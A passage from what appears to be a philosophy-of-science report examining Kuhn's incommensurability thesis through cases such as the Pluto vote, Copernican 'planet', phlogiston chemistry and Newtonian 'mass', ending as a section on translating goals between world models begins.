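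Nobody calls the 2006 vote on the definition of a planet a scientific revolution. Ron Ekers, then the IAU's president, pointed out in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* (Ekers 2006), a statement for the assembly, that no national or international law can enforce such decisions. The AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006) told teachers that planetary scientists certainly did not all agree with the definition, and that some were protesting how the vote was conducted. It added that Pluto was still orbiting the Sun and that a spacecraft would still visit it in 2015.

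The triviality charge is false as a claim about every revision, since isotopes are a clear exception. But the Pluto case shows that crossing alone does not make a revision important. Kuhn could accept the Pluto vote as a very small revolution, since he allowed for small ones, but he would then have to admit that incommensurability can arise from a vote that changes nobody's expectations of what they will see through a telescope. The alternative is to look for a stricter criterion.

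The vote offers some support for Kuhn's no-overlap principle. "Dwarf planet" sounds like a kind of planet, but the IAU declared the two classes distinct, so no body could belong to both.

### Reading an old list with new words

Crossing is supposed to matter because it makes translation fail. One can measure how badly translation fails for "planet" by reading Ptolemy's word in its Copernican sense and counting how many of the eight bodies are then misclassified. The counts in the table are original to this report.

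| Copernican reading of Ptolemy's "planet" | Bodies misjudged | Number |
|---|---|---|
| planet | Sun, Moon, Earth | 3 |
| planet or satellite | Sun, Earth | 2 |
| planet or star | Moon, Earth | 2 |
| planet, satellite or star | Earth | 1 |
| body that circles the Earth | Mercury, Venus, Sun, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 6 |
| body that moves against the fixed stars as seen from the Earth | none | 0 |

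The first four readings combine whole Copernican kinds. Combinations without "planet" do worse, with five or more mistakes. No combination is entirely correct, because the Earth and Mars belong to the same Copernican kind, so every combination must include both or neither.

The reading with only one mistake is weaker than it looks because it classifies everything in the table as a planet. If we add any two fixed stars to the table, it makes three mistakes, while "planet or satellite" makes two.

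The last reading has no mistakes and uses only words that both sides understand. Whether it is a translation in Kuhn's sense depends on what a translation must preserve. Martin Carrier (2004), in *Semantic Incommensurability and Empirical Comparability*, argues that a translation must keep a word's conditions of application, meaning the situations to which people apply it, and its inferential relations, meaning what people may conclude from applying it. For example, "Wilfried is a bachelor" entails "Wilfried is not divorced", and a translation that lost this inference would be bad.

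"Moves against the fixed stars" meets the first condition but not the second. From "Mars is a planet", a Ptolemaic astronomer could conclude that Mars circles the Earth. From "Mars moves against the fixed stars", a Copernican can conclude nothing about what Mars circles, because the phrase also applies to the Moon, which circles the Earth, and to the Sun, which circles neither the Earth nor Mars. "Body that circles the Earth" keeps the inference but misclassifies six of the eight bodies. Carrier finds the same dilemma in his own example from physics, discussed below.

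So the description is not a translation if the expectation of circling the Earth belongs to the meaning of "planet", as Kuhn thought, but one can doubt this. According to *The IAU Planet Definition Draft Resolution*, the word originally described "wanderers", known only as moving lights in the sky. If "planet" still meant no more than that in 1500, the description translates it perfectly, and the Ptolemaic astronomers merely had a further belief, that the wanderers circle the Earth. The category of the seven wanderers would still cross that of the six bodies Copernicans call planets, so crossing would have occurred without any failure of translation.

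Argamakova (2023), in *Incommensurability of Theories as Incompatibility of Taxonomic Categories*, raises a doubt like Davidson's and concludes that Kuhn's distinction between translating a language and learning it remains unclear. For "planet", at least, the distinction depends on how many of the old expectations we require the new phrase to preserve.

### Crossing kinds inside one science

The criterion compares an old lexicon with a new one, but kinds also cross within a single lexicon. McDonough's best example is the periodic table. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, and also into families, the table's columns. Nitrogen's family includes arsenic, a semimetal, and bismuth, a metal. Bismuth therefore belongs to both this family and the metals, while nitrogen belongs only to the family and iron only to the metals. Chemists rely on both classifications and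 find regularities in each.

Hacking, who formally defined Kuhn's tree, had noticed one such case. Arsenic is a poisonous mineral and hemlock a poisonous vegetable, so "poison" crosses both "mineral" and "vegetable". To keep the tree, he argued that "poison" is not a scientific kind, because there is not an inexhaustible amount to learn about poisons in general. McDonough replies that this does not help with metals and halogens, which are clearly scientific kinds. He adds that we cannot know which kinds are inexhaustible, and that chemists would be unlikely to drop a useful kind just because they had finished learning about it.

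McDonough then points out that Kuhn used the no-overlap principle both to forbid crossing within a single taxonomy and to forbid it between rival ones. Whether either astronomy forms a tree on its own doesn't affect whether the two conflict. Because incommensurability concerns only the relation between rivals, McDonough proposes dropping the first ban and keeping the second.

McDonough illustrates the second ban with two ways of sorting the letters A to E. In the journal's digitised text, System 1 has the sets {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and System 2 has {A, B}, {C} and {D}. He says that the two systems' kinds crosscut, and that importing kinds from one into the other would spoil the tree. But none of these sets crosscut. {A} and {B} lie inside {A, B}, and {C} and {D} lie inside {C, D}, so all six sets fit in a single tree. The letter E appears in neither system's smaller sets, which suggests a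 slip in the diagram. A pair such as {A, B} and {B, C} would have made his point. His diagram is closer to the discovery of isotopes, where one scheme divides what the other leaves whole.

The slip does not damage his argument, but dropping the first ban creates a difficulty. On Kuhn's account, the Ptolemaic "planet" is kept out of the Copernican lexicon because it crosses kinds in that lexicon. This can't be the reason if lexicons are already full of crossing kinds. Physicists, for instance, group atoms of mass number 40 together. This kind includes most argon and most calcium and crosses both elements, yet it causes no trouble.

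McDonough's wider account suggests another reason. He holds that a research community's scientific kinds are among its shared presuppositions, and that fully endorsing those presuppositions means believing that the kinds are the best available description of the community's subject. Someone can understand two rival sets of kinds but can't consider each the best. This explains why nobody endorses both astronomies, but the explanation relies on rivalry, and crossing is only a symptom of that rivalry.

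McDonough also doubts that the trouble between rival theories has to involve translation. His example is a pair of rummy games, Panguingue and Canasta. An experienced Panguingue player may throw away a six and a seven when she first plays Canasta, because a Panguingue pack has no eights. A complete beginner would not make this mistake. Similarly, someone trained in Newtonian mechanics may misread Aristotle in ways that a novice would not. Differences in the two games' rules for dealing and scoring cause mistakes too. McDonough concludes that philosophers should look for the sources of incommensurability in all the presuppositions of a science, not only in its classification. This may be good advice for a historian, but it makes the thesis easier to satisfy and so strengthens the charge that it is trivial.

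### Changed words and continuous histories

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi doubts that Kuhn ever gave a good argument for his thesis. Mizrahi reconstructs the argument in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*. On his reading, Kuhn observes that words such as "mass" refer to different things in successive theories and that words such as "phlogiston" disappear, and concludes that the theories are taxonomically incommensurable.

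Mizrahi answers with counterexamples. "Kid" means a young goat in biology and a child in everyday speech, but nobody thinks that biology and everyday speech are incommensurable. Designers of desktop computers use the term WIMP for an interface of windows, icons, menus and a pointer. Designers of tablets have dropped the term, but the same principles of computing govern both machines. Incommensurability does not follow even in the case of phlogiston. Chemists knew that some metals gain weight when they burn, and some of them supposed that the phlogiston leaving the metal had negative weight. They could have said instead that the metal loses phlogiston and gains oxygen. The new kind, oxygen, would then have supplemented the old one.

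These examples show, as Sankey's swapped cats and dogs did, that changing or abandoning a word doesn't by itself imply incommensurability. They don't affect the crossing test, which already gives the verdicts Mizrahi wants. No young goat is a child, so the two kinds called "kid" share no members and can't cross. "Phlogiston" is a harder case because, if nothing is phlogiston, the kind has no members and can't cross any other. The test can then apply only to neighbouring kinds, such as the sorts of air that chemists used the word to distinguish.

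Mizrahi also objects to the no-overlap principle on the grounds that "puppy" and "dog" overlap although they are not species and genus. But every puppy is a dog, so one kind contains the other. "Puppy" and "poodle" would have been a better counterexample, since some puppies are poodles but neither kind contains the other.

A more serious objection rests on Kripke's distinction between what a word refers to in a language and what a speaker uses it to refer to on some occasion. Mizrahi suggests that "planet" may have always referred to the same things, even though Ptolemaic astronomers used it for others. If so, there was only one kind, so no kinds crossed, and Copernicus corrected an error, as the ulcer researchers did. But the distinction works best for slips by individual speakers. Calling the Sun a planet was the whole profession's settled practice for well over a thousand years, and it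 is hard to see what else could have determined the word's reference.

There is also a difference between "planet" and "stress-induced" that Mizrahi overlooks. The doctors' old rule, together with the new facts, gives the new list of stress-induced diseases. But no rule that a Ptolemaic astronomer used gives the Copernican list of planets, however many facts he learns. "Wanders among the stars" gives seven bodies, and "circles the Earth" gives only the Moon. To get the Copernican six, he needs a new rule, such as "circles the Sun". This is a reason to treat Copernicus's change as a change of kinds, and it does not depend on how much of astronomy goes into the meaning of a word.

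Mizrahi's other argument is historical. Even if some episodes fit Kuhn's thesis, he says, it would be hasty to generalise from them, because one can pick other episodes that look continuous. His example is the discovery of how blood gets from the arteries to the veins. Galen thought that blood passed between the two sides of the heart through pores in the dividing wall. In 1543 Andreas Vesalius reported that he could find no such pores, and in 1559 Realdus Columbus argued that the blood goes round through the lungs. Harvey knew that the blood must return from the arteries to the veins, but as late as 1648 he insisted that nobody had seen the connecting channels, or anastomoses. After his death Marcello Malpighi found them in the lungs of frogs with a microscope. Mizrahi sees continuity here because the anatomists worked on inherited problems, and later ones revived an old concept and added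 it to the new theory. He claims only that this gives a reason to doubt that the thesis holds in general, not that it refutes Kuhn.

The continuity is real, but kinds still cross in this episode. The passage that Mizrahi quotes from Columbus mentions an "artery-like vein" that carries blood to the lungs and a "vein-like artery" that brings it back. In Galen's tradition the first was a vein and the second an artery. Anatomists now classify vessels by whether they carry blood to the heart or away from it, so they call the first the pulmonary artery and the second the pulmonary vein. Galen's "vein" and the modern "vein" therefore share most of their members, including the great vein that enters the heart, but each includes a vessel that the other leaves out. Bird used Harvey's discovery as an example of a revolution that had little to do with classification, but a defender of Kuhn can't safely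 use it as an example of revision without crossing. This gives some support to the critic who expects every serious revision to produce a crossing somewhere, though isotopes remain a problem for that view.

Mizrahi says that the main rival of Copernicus's system was Tycho Brahe's, not Ptolemy's. In Brahe's system the Sun and the Moon circle the Earth, and the other planets circle the Sun. Suppose a follower of Brahe had reserved "planet" for bodies that circle the Sun. He would have counted five planets, all of which are among both Ptolemy's seven and Copernicus's six. Neither the step from seven to five nor the step from five to six would then involve a crossing, although the direct change from seven to six does. Any crossing can be divided like this, by first dropping the old members and then adding the new ones. The test's verdict therefore depends on which two moments the historian compares.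 Kuhn would probably have accepted this, given his late view that a change of lexicon can be seen only in hindsight.

Defenders might answer Mizrahi's charge of hasty generalisation by saying that the thesis covers only some episodes. Mizrahi replies that it would then be no more than an interesting observation, like the fact that some discoveries turn out to be frauds, and would neither explain nor predict anything. But a claim of the form "where kinds cross, such-and-such follows" can be general even if kinds seldom cross. It needs a clear condition and a real consequence, and the doubt about Kuhn's claim is whether crossing has the consequence he gave it.

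### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Carrier thinks that kinds can be cross-classified without translation failing, and that translation can fail without cross-classification. In the abstract of *Changing Laws and Shifting Concepts* (2001), he says only that failures of translation are "correlated with" the cross-classification of kinds. Hatef (2019) reports Carrier's reasons in *Untranslatability of Theories with Different Vocabularies*.

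Translation can fail even when kinds do not cross, because two terms can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning. "Featherless biped" and "rational animal" are a philosopher's stock example, since both pick out human beings. But a plucked chicken is relevant to the first phrase and not to the second. People draw different conclusions from the two phrases, so neither translates the other.

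Crossing is not sufficient for incommensurability either. One language might divide woody plants into trees and shrubs, and another into deciduous plants and conifers. The kinds cross, since some conifers are trees and others are shrubs. But a botanist can combine the two schemes into one with four classes, such as coniferous shrubs and deciduous trees, and can then say everything that either language could.

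Hatef answers that the four-class scheme is a third language. Whether one language translates into another depends on the two languages as they are, so repairing them changes the question. He is right by Kuhn's rules for translation, but that isn't enough for his argument. If adding a few classes to a language fixes the problem and nobody has to give up anything, the failure was minor, much like the French lack of a single word for "mat".

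One can always make such a repair as far as membership goes. The two astronomies yield three classes: the five planets they share; the Sun and Moon, which are planets only for Ptolemy; and the Earth, which is a planet only for Copernicus. Ptolemy's planets are the first two classes, and Copernicus's are the first and third. Any two classifications of the same things can be combined in this way, so crossing alone never rules out a joint scheme.

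A botanist can expect a pine to behave both as a tree and as a conifer. An astronomer can use the three classes to record what each side called a planet but, unlike the botanist, he can't hold both sides' expectations about the five shared bodies.

### Stricter tests

This points to a criterion based on laws, which is Carrier's own view. He illustrates it with two theories that share a formula. Around 1900 Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through the ether, a motionless medium that fills all space, and that a body moving through the ether shrinks in its direction of motion. Its length is

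L = L₀ √(1 − v²/c²)

where L₀ is its length at rest, c is the speed of light and v is the body's speed through the ether. Einstein's theory of relativity has the same formula but no ether, and v is the speed of the body relative to an observer. Carrier compares the two theories in four situations.

| Situation | Lorentz: is the body shorter? | Einstein: is the body shorter for this observer? |
|---|---|---|
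| Body and observer both at rest in the ether | no | no |
| Body moving, observer at rest | yes | yes |
| Body at rest, observer moving | no; the observer shrinks, so the body looks longer | yes |
| Body and observer moving together | yes, but the measuring rods shrink as well | no |

Lorentz puts the second and fourth situations in one kind because the body is moving through the ether in both. Einstein puts the second and third in one kind because body and observer are in relative motion in both. The two kinds share only the second situation, so they overlap without either containing the other. Carrier argues that translation ultimately fails because the laws change, and that the rearrangement of kinds follows from that change.

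Carrier also uses laws to keep the thesis from becoming trivial. He requires that the laws of the two theories contradict each other, which they can do only if they deal with some of the same phenomena. This excludes pairs such as Lorentz's electrodynamics and Darwin's theory of natural selection. Nobody can express the first in the vocabulary of the second, but nothing interesting follows, because the two theories don't contradict each other.

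Le Bihan (2004), in *Saving incommensurability*, objects that a logical asymmetry between Carrier's two determinants of meaning keeps his argument from reaching its goal. Carrier's own account contains one such asymmetry, since he says that the network of laws determines which situations a concept properly applies to. The conditions of application are therefore not independent of the inferential relations. If the laws settle both, the dilemma about translation reduces to the observation that the laws have changed.

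That would be a problem, because a change of laws alone is a poor criterion. Hatef formulates a version on which two theories are untranslatable whenever their laws and permitted inferences don't correspond, and he concedes that this makes most pairs of theories untranslatable, whether or not a revolution separates them. On that criterion, the triviality charge would be nearly correct.

A combined criterion does better. Under it, a revision counts only if an old kind and a new kind cross and the laws or general expectations attached to them contradict each other about the members they share. This excludes trees and conifers, as well as the crossing families of the periodic table. It also excludes Pluto's reclassification, because the old word "planet" had led nobody to expect that Pluto had cleared its neighbourhood, and astronomers predicted the same orbit for it after the vote as before.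 Copernicus's revision of "planet" still counts, because Mars was a planet both before and after it but was expected to circle the Earth under the old system and the Sun under the new one. The revision of Galen's veins counts too, because his followers expected blood to flow outwards through the great vein to nourish the body, whereas Harvey's expected it to flow back to the heart.

Another stricter test would require a whole cluster of words to change together, in line with the emphasis on small groups of words in Kuhn's 1982 paper and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But this requirement is less strict than it sounds. The IAU's vote introduced three classes at once (planets, dwarf planets and small Solar System bodies) and defined them partly by contrast with one another. The discovery of isotopes also changed a cluster, because chemists had to separate the idea of an element from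 that of a fixed atomic weight. Copernicus's change reached further, into what people meant by "star" and "Earth", but nobody has said how many words make a cluster large enough. Cluster size is a sensible measure of how disruptive a revision is, but it gives no sharp line between revisions that count and those that do not.

A critic can object that the combined criterion really depends only on the contradiction between laws, which is familiar among rival theories. But crossing also keeps the two sides from stating their disagreement in a shared general sentence. Dalton's followers and Soddy could state their disagreement about chlorine in one sentence, "all atoms of chlorine weigh the same", which Dalton's followers accepted and Soddy denied. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers have no such sentence about planets. "Planets circle the Sun" is a claim about seven bodies for the Ptolemaic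 astronomer and six for the Copernican, so when the first denies it he is not denying what the second asserts. To disagree about the same thing, they have to give up the word "planet" and argue about particular bodies such as Mars.

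## What survives comparison: phlogiston and mass

Phlogiston and mass are harder tests of the weakness charge than astronomy is. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers could drop the word "planet" and argue about Mars, because both could see it. In the other two cases there is no such body to point to. Eighteenth-century chemists argued about phlogiston, which does not exist. Physicists after Newton kept his word "mass", but Einstein's theory has two quantities where Newton's had one.

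### The phlogiston theory

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century, and it still dominated chemistry in 1772. According to the theory, anything that burns contains phlogiston and releases it into the air. Charcoal leaves little ash because it is almost all phlogiston, and a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air around it can absorb no more. Metals were thought to contain phlogiston too. Lead heated in air turns into a powder, called a calx, and the theory explained this as the lead losing its phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into metal, supposedly because phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx. The theory therefore explained burning, rusting and the smelting of ores with one idea.

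In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought air that had lost its phlogiston could absorb the most. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier named the gas oxygen and argued that burning things combine with it. He held that a calx was a metal combined with oxygen and that phlogiston did not exist.

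### One expression, several referents

If "dephlogisticated air" means "air that has lost its phlogiston", it refers to nothing. But Priestley breathed the gas and reported that his chest felt light afterwards, and he was surely describing the effects of something real.

In 1978 Philip Kitcher proposed that philosophers should ask what each use of an expression like "dephlogisticated air" refers to, not what the expression refers to in general. A speaker sometimes fixes its reference by a sample and sometimes by a description. When Priestley wrote about the gas he had breathed, he referred to oxygen, and what he said could be true. When he explained that dephlogisticated air is what remains after air gives up its phlogiston, he referred to nothing. To decide which kind of use a passage contains, a reader asks what Priestley mainly meant to talk about on that occasion. Sankey notes that the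 scientists themselves may see no difference, because they believe both methods pick out the same thing.

Kitcher could therefore accept that the concept had changed and still deny that this made the two theories impossible to compare. Kitcher (1982) developed the account further, partly to show how later theories refine the concepts of earlier ones.

In his 1982 reply, Kuhn agreed that historians can use modern words to find out what old ones referred to, but denied that the result is a translation. He objected that Kitcher treats preserving reference as the only test of a translation. Priestley, for example, held that candles burn so well in dephlogisticated air because it has no phlogiston and so readily absorbs what the flame gives off. If we write "oxygen" for the gas and leave a blank for the phlogiston, we keep a true report about candles but lose Priestley's reason for it. The reader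 can't see why Priestley thought one sentence followed from another. Kuhn thought that a historian who produces such a text has rewritten Priestley.

Kuhn had a similar complaint about definitions that identify a theoretical term by its role in a theory. In a passage McDowell quotes, Kuhn says that a reader who has worked out what such a term refers to in one sentence has to start again when the term next appears. Kitcher's method also requires a reader to judge each use separately.

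Kuhn's reply is convincing about translation, because an old expression that a modern reader has to replace in several ways, and sometimes can't replace at all, has no modern equivalent. But the reply does little to answer the weakness charge. Anyone can test what Priestley said about the gas in his flask, whatever else he believed about it, and modern readers can follow his explanation well enough to identify its mistake, the claim that flames give off phlogiston.

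### What chemists could weigh

Metals gain weight when they turn into calxes, which seems to refute the theory that they lose phlogiston. Hasok Chang explains in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that most phlogiston chemists accepted that something from the air joins the metal while phlogiston leaves it, and only a few explained the gain by giving phlogiston a negative weight.

Phlogiston theorists then had to say what joined the metal when it became a calx. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan suggested that a calx may contain water or "fixed air", now called carbon dioxide. Experimenters found that they could get fixed air out of a calx only if it contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan eventually gave up the phlogiston theory. Chemists did not have to agree on the meaning of "phlogiston" to see that the experiments counted against him.

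In 1783 Priestley heated lead calx with a burning lens in "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. The gas disappeared and the calx became lead, so he concluded that the calx had absorbed the gas and that the gas was phlogiston. Lavoisier answered that the calx must have lost oxygen, which had joined with the gas to form water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he could easily have missed a little extra water. He repeated it over mercury and found the water.

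Priestley then adopted a new version of the phlogiston theory from the English chemist Henry Cavendish, rather than following Lavoisier. Cavendish thought that water was a simple substance, that inflammable air was water with phlogiston added, and that dephlogisticated air was water deprived of phlogiston. The table shows what the two theories imply for three experiments, using modern weights and assuming that phlogiston weighs too little to notice.

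| Experiment | What the balance shows | Lavoisier | Cavendish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn 1 g of inflammable air in 8 g of dephlogisticated air | 9 g of water | The two gases combine to form water | Phlogiston passes from one gas to the other, and both become plain water |
| Heat 104 g of lead in dephlogisticated air | 112 g of calx | The lead takes up 8 g of oxygen | The lead gives its phlogiston to 8 g of the gas, which becomes water and stays in the calx |
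| Heat that calx in 1 g of inflammable air | 104 g of lead and 9 g of water | The hydrogen removes the oxygen and forms water | The calx takes phlogiston from the gas and releases its water |

The two theories agree about every weight, as Cavendish saw. In 1784 he wrote that a body ends up the same whether it gains dephlogisticated air or loses its phlogiston and gains water. He thought it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment" which view was truer, and he kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well.

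Kuhn held that comparison with the evidence alone can't decide between such theories, because no single language can state both. He is right that the evidence from these three experiments doesn't decide between them, but the lack of a common language isn't the reason. Cavendish stated the rival view in his own vocabulary and compared the two, and they fit the evidence equally well. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, also find substantial structural continuity between the phlogiston and oxygen theories, which one would expect if the two theories' accounts of such experiments correspond step by step.

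Other evidence went against Lavoisier. He thought that oxygen made acids acidic, but nobody could get oxygen out of muriatic (now hydrochloric) acid. Humphry Davy later argued that it contains only hydrogen and chlorine. Lavoisier also thought that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which releases a fluid called caloric as it condenses. But gunpowder burns well without surrounding oxygen gas, and burning carbon gives off heat even though its product is a gas.

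Philosophers disagree about how the two sides compared overall. Kitcher argued in 1993 that the phlogiston theories could not cope with the evidence of the 1780s. Chang objects that Kitcher treats Kirwan's tangled theory as typical and does not assess Cavendish's later one. Chang thinks it is hard to say which side had the better record, because nobody had a measure that combined successes and failures of such different kinds. This seems fair for the 1780s, but it doesn't show that Cavendish's theory would have kept up with later discoveries. The agreement about three experiments on weight also covers only a small part of chemistry.

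### What the new chemistry stopped explaining

In *Structure* Kuhn pointed out that phlogiston chemists could explain why metals such as iron, copper and lead all shine and bend, although their ores look very different. These chemists held that all metals contain phlogiston, which makes them metallic. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate simple substance, so he could not explain the shared properties by a common ingredient. Chemists did not have an accepted explanation again until the twentieth century, when physicists traced these properties to electrons that move freely through a metal.

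Philosophers call such a loss "Kuhn loss". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from physics. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract one another, and his followers later stopped treating this as a proper question. Einstein's general theory of relativity revived the question and answered it.

Chemists had also used phlogiston to explain some of what scientists now explain in terms of energy. Chang cites a study by Douglas Allchin, who found that many chemists accepted oxygen to account for weights and kept phlogiston to account for heat and light. Mizrahi's suggestion that chemists could have kept phlogiston and added oxygen therefore describes what many of them did.

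Chang uses such cases to argue against the usual story of a sudden and almost unanimous conversion to Lavoisier's theory. Some older chemists, including Priestley and James Watt, never converted. Others, like Cavendish and the German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, thought the evidence did not settle the question. Davy and other younger chemists learned Lavoisier's system and then attacked it.

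Some of them also knew that a word can commit its user to a theory. Lichtenberg was annoyed that the French chemists' new names forced people to choose too early. In 1800 Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel to write "radiant heat" instead of "caloric", since "caloric" would suggest that he accepted a chemistry he had probably never examined. Herschel happily agreed and said the new phrase expressed his meaning extremely well. In this small example, a neutral expression was easy to find.

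None of these losses depends on a failure of translation. Lavoisier could understand the question of why metals are alike, and a phlogiston chemist could complain in plain French that Lavoisier had not answered it. The two sides disagreed about how much the question mattered. Chang considers this a clear case of methodological incommensurability, meaning that they judged theories by different standards. He finds it "more debatable" whether there was any significant semantic incommensurability.

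The crossing test supports Chang's doubt. Phlogiston chemists considered water simple and metals compound, while Lavoisier thought the reverse. But Chang quotes the historian Mi Gyung Kim, who denies that Lavoisier's own contribution was the analytic definition of an element as a substance that nobody can break down further. If both sides used that definition, the kind "simple substance" did not change, and they disagreed about which substances belonged to it, much as doctors disagreed about which diseases stress caused.

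Kuhn's own candidates were better chosen. Sankey quotes him as saying that "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" form a set that people must learn together. A principle was an ingredient that gave its character to whatever contained it, as phlogiston made metals metallic. Later chemists thought of ingredients as building blocks that have definite weights and regroup without passing on their properties. To them, asking which ingredient makes a metal metallic assumes something false, and that assumption may be one of Wang's failed presuppositions.

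However, this change did not separate Lavoisier from Priestley. The word "oxygen" means "acid-generator", and Lavoisier thought that oxygen made acids acidic just as Priestley thought that phlogiston made metals metallic. Caloric was another principle, which made things fluid. Chang agrees with historians who think the Chemical Revolution ended with Dalton's atoms, not with Lavoisier. He also thinks phlogiston never came back, even after chemists had abandoned Lavoisier's theories of acids and heat, because chemistry gradually moved to building blocks. So there was probably a deep change in vocabulary, but it did not divide the chemists who had to choose between phlogiston and oxygen in the 1780s.

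### Newton's word "mass"

Kuhn already used "mass" in 1962 to deny that Newton's mechanics is a special case of Einstein's, even when physicists limit Einstein's equations to speeds far below that of light. Newton's mass is conserved, he wrote, while Einstein's can turn into energy. *Meaning spaces* reads this passage as clearly stating that the reference of "mass" is unstable. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change*, contrasts the passage with the general agreement among physicists that classical mechanics is a limiting case of relativity. He quotes the physicist Lev Landau, who obtained classical mechanics by letting the speed of light go to infinity in the relativistic formulas.

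By 1976 Kuhn was saying that comparing theories "demands only the identification of reference". But Newton's "mass" seems to fail even this requirement if it has no single referent.

Hartry Field took up this difficulty in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). In relativity, a body has a rest mass, m₀, which is the same for every observer. It also has a relativistic mass, m, which depends on its speed v relative to the observer:

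m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Take a body with a rest mass of 1 kg that moves at 0.6 of the speed of light. The square root is √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8, so its relativistic mass is 1/0.8, or 1.25 kg. For an observer who travels with the body, both masses are 1 kg.

Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass satisfies only the first belief, and rest mass only the second. For example, a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, or about 180,000 km per second, has a momentum of about 225,000 kg km/s. This is its speed times its relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, whereas multiplying by its rest mass gives only 180,000. Field argued that nothing in Newton's use of the word "mass" settles which of the two quantities he meant, and that the word partially referred to both.

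This gives a rule for judging Newton's sentences. A sentence is true if it is true whichever of the two quantities "mass" stands for, false if it is false either way, and otherwise neither. The table applies the rule to statements that a Newtonian would accept. In the third row, two bodies, each with a rest mass of 1 kg and moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together. According to relativity, they form a motionless lump with a rest mass of 2.5 kg if no heat escapes.

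| Newtonian statement | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| Mass is the same for every observer | true | false | neither |
| The total mass is the same before and after the collision | false (2 kg, then 2.5 kg) | true (2.5 kg both times) | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same for every observer | false | false | false |
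| Of two bodies at rest, the one with more mass is harder to set moving | true | true | true |

The fourth row matters most for the weakness charge. Two of Newton's principles are neither true nor false separately, but together they are false, because no single quantity satisfies both. Physicists who choose between theories judge sets of principles, so they can reject Newton's theory for high speeds without first deciding what his word "mass" meant.

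They can also test the theories on bodies at rest, for which the two masses are equal. The colliding bodies are at rest before someone sets them moving, and the lump is at rest afterwards, so both sides can weigh them on an ordinary balance. A Newtonian expects the lump to weigh as much as the two bodies together, while a follower of Einstein expects it to weigh a quarter more. Nobody can do this with kilogram weights, but physicists routinely see new mass appear when fast particles collide.

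At everyday speeds, relativistic mass and rest mass are almost indistinguishable. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 km per second, and even at that speed the relativistic mass of a 1 kg body exceeds its rest mass by only about five millionths of a gram. Kuhn insisted that we must not think of Newton's mass and Einstein's as the same thing, even at low speeds. He may be right about the concepts, but no instrument Newton could have used would have detected the difference between the two quantities.

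The split may not belong to the word "mass" at all. Physicists now mostly use the word for rest mass alone, and they can keep the rule that momentum is mass times velocity by changing what counts as velocity. A clock that travels with the body runs slow by a factor of 1.25. Dividing the distance covered by the time on that clock gives a speed of 0.75 of the speed of light, and multiplying this by 1 kg gives the same momentum as before. This leaves "mass" with one referent but gives "velocity" two candidates. It supports Kuhn's claim that such words change meaning together, since we can partly choose which word to call ambiguous. But that choice doesn't change the momentum or what the balance shows.

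The case of "mass" also may not be typical. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing settles exactly which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but that this vagueness does not normally make their reference indeterminate. If he is right, most old terms refer to one thing or to nothing, and "mass" is an exception.

### Reference and the choice of theory

The examples so far give three outcomes for the reference of an old term.

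| Outcome | Example | What scientists can still compare | Does it obstruct the choice between theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both theories refer to the same thing | "Mars"; "dephlogisticated air" when Priestley describes the gas he collected | What each theory says about that thing | No |
| The old term refers partly to each of two successors | Newton's "mass" | Sets of principles, and measurements for which the two successors agree | No, although some single sentences get no verdict |
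| The old term refers to nothing | "Phlogiston" in "burning bodies release phlogiston" | Weights, gases, water and anything else that neighbouring words refer to | Not by itself |

Chemists could choose between the two theories because both sides had words that referred to lead, water and grams. A term that refers to nothing, such as "phlogiston", would obstruct that choice if every word around it also failed to refer. Here again, comparison is possible because incommensurability affects only small groups of words, as Kuhn claimed.

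The second outcome is more troublesome than the table suggests for anyone who wants to know whether a single old sentence is true. If a historian asks whether Newton was right that momentum is mass times velocity, Field's rule gives no answer. Physicists do not need one, because they are choosing a theory to use and can say exactly what Newton got right under each reading of "mass".

McDowell (2025) objects to treating reference as the main question. He points out that Kuhn praised the causal theory of reference and thought it worked well for "gold" and for individual bodies such as the Earth and the Moon. To refute incommensurability, a critic must therefore show in each case that scientists did not reattach the word to different things. More generally, McDowell thinks that to understand an old vocabulary we have to recognise the problems scientists developed it to solve. He reads Kuhn's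 late thesis as still being about scientific practice and not only about meaning.

This is a good account of what Kitcher's method misses in Priestley, whose vocabulary tied the behaviour of a flame to the nature of metals. It answers the weakness charge less well. Chemists in 1790 could say which problems each theory solved, including why metals resemble one another, but they disagreed about how much each problem should count. That disagreement made the choice between the theories harder, but it would have arisen even if every word of the old chemistry had had an exact equivalent in the new.

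## Carrying a goal from one world model into another

Scientists comparing two theories can choose the cases on which to compare them, as astronomers could with Mars and physicists can with bodies at rest. Someone with a goal has less freedom, because the goal has to rank every outcome they might bring about, including outcomes nobody had thought of when the goal was stated. Failures of translation that do little harm to theory choice might therefore do more harm to goals.

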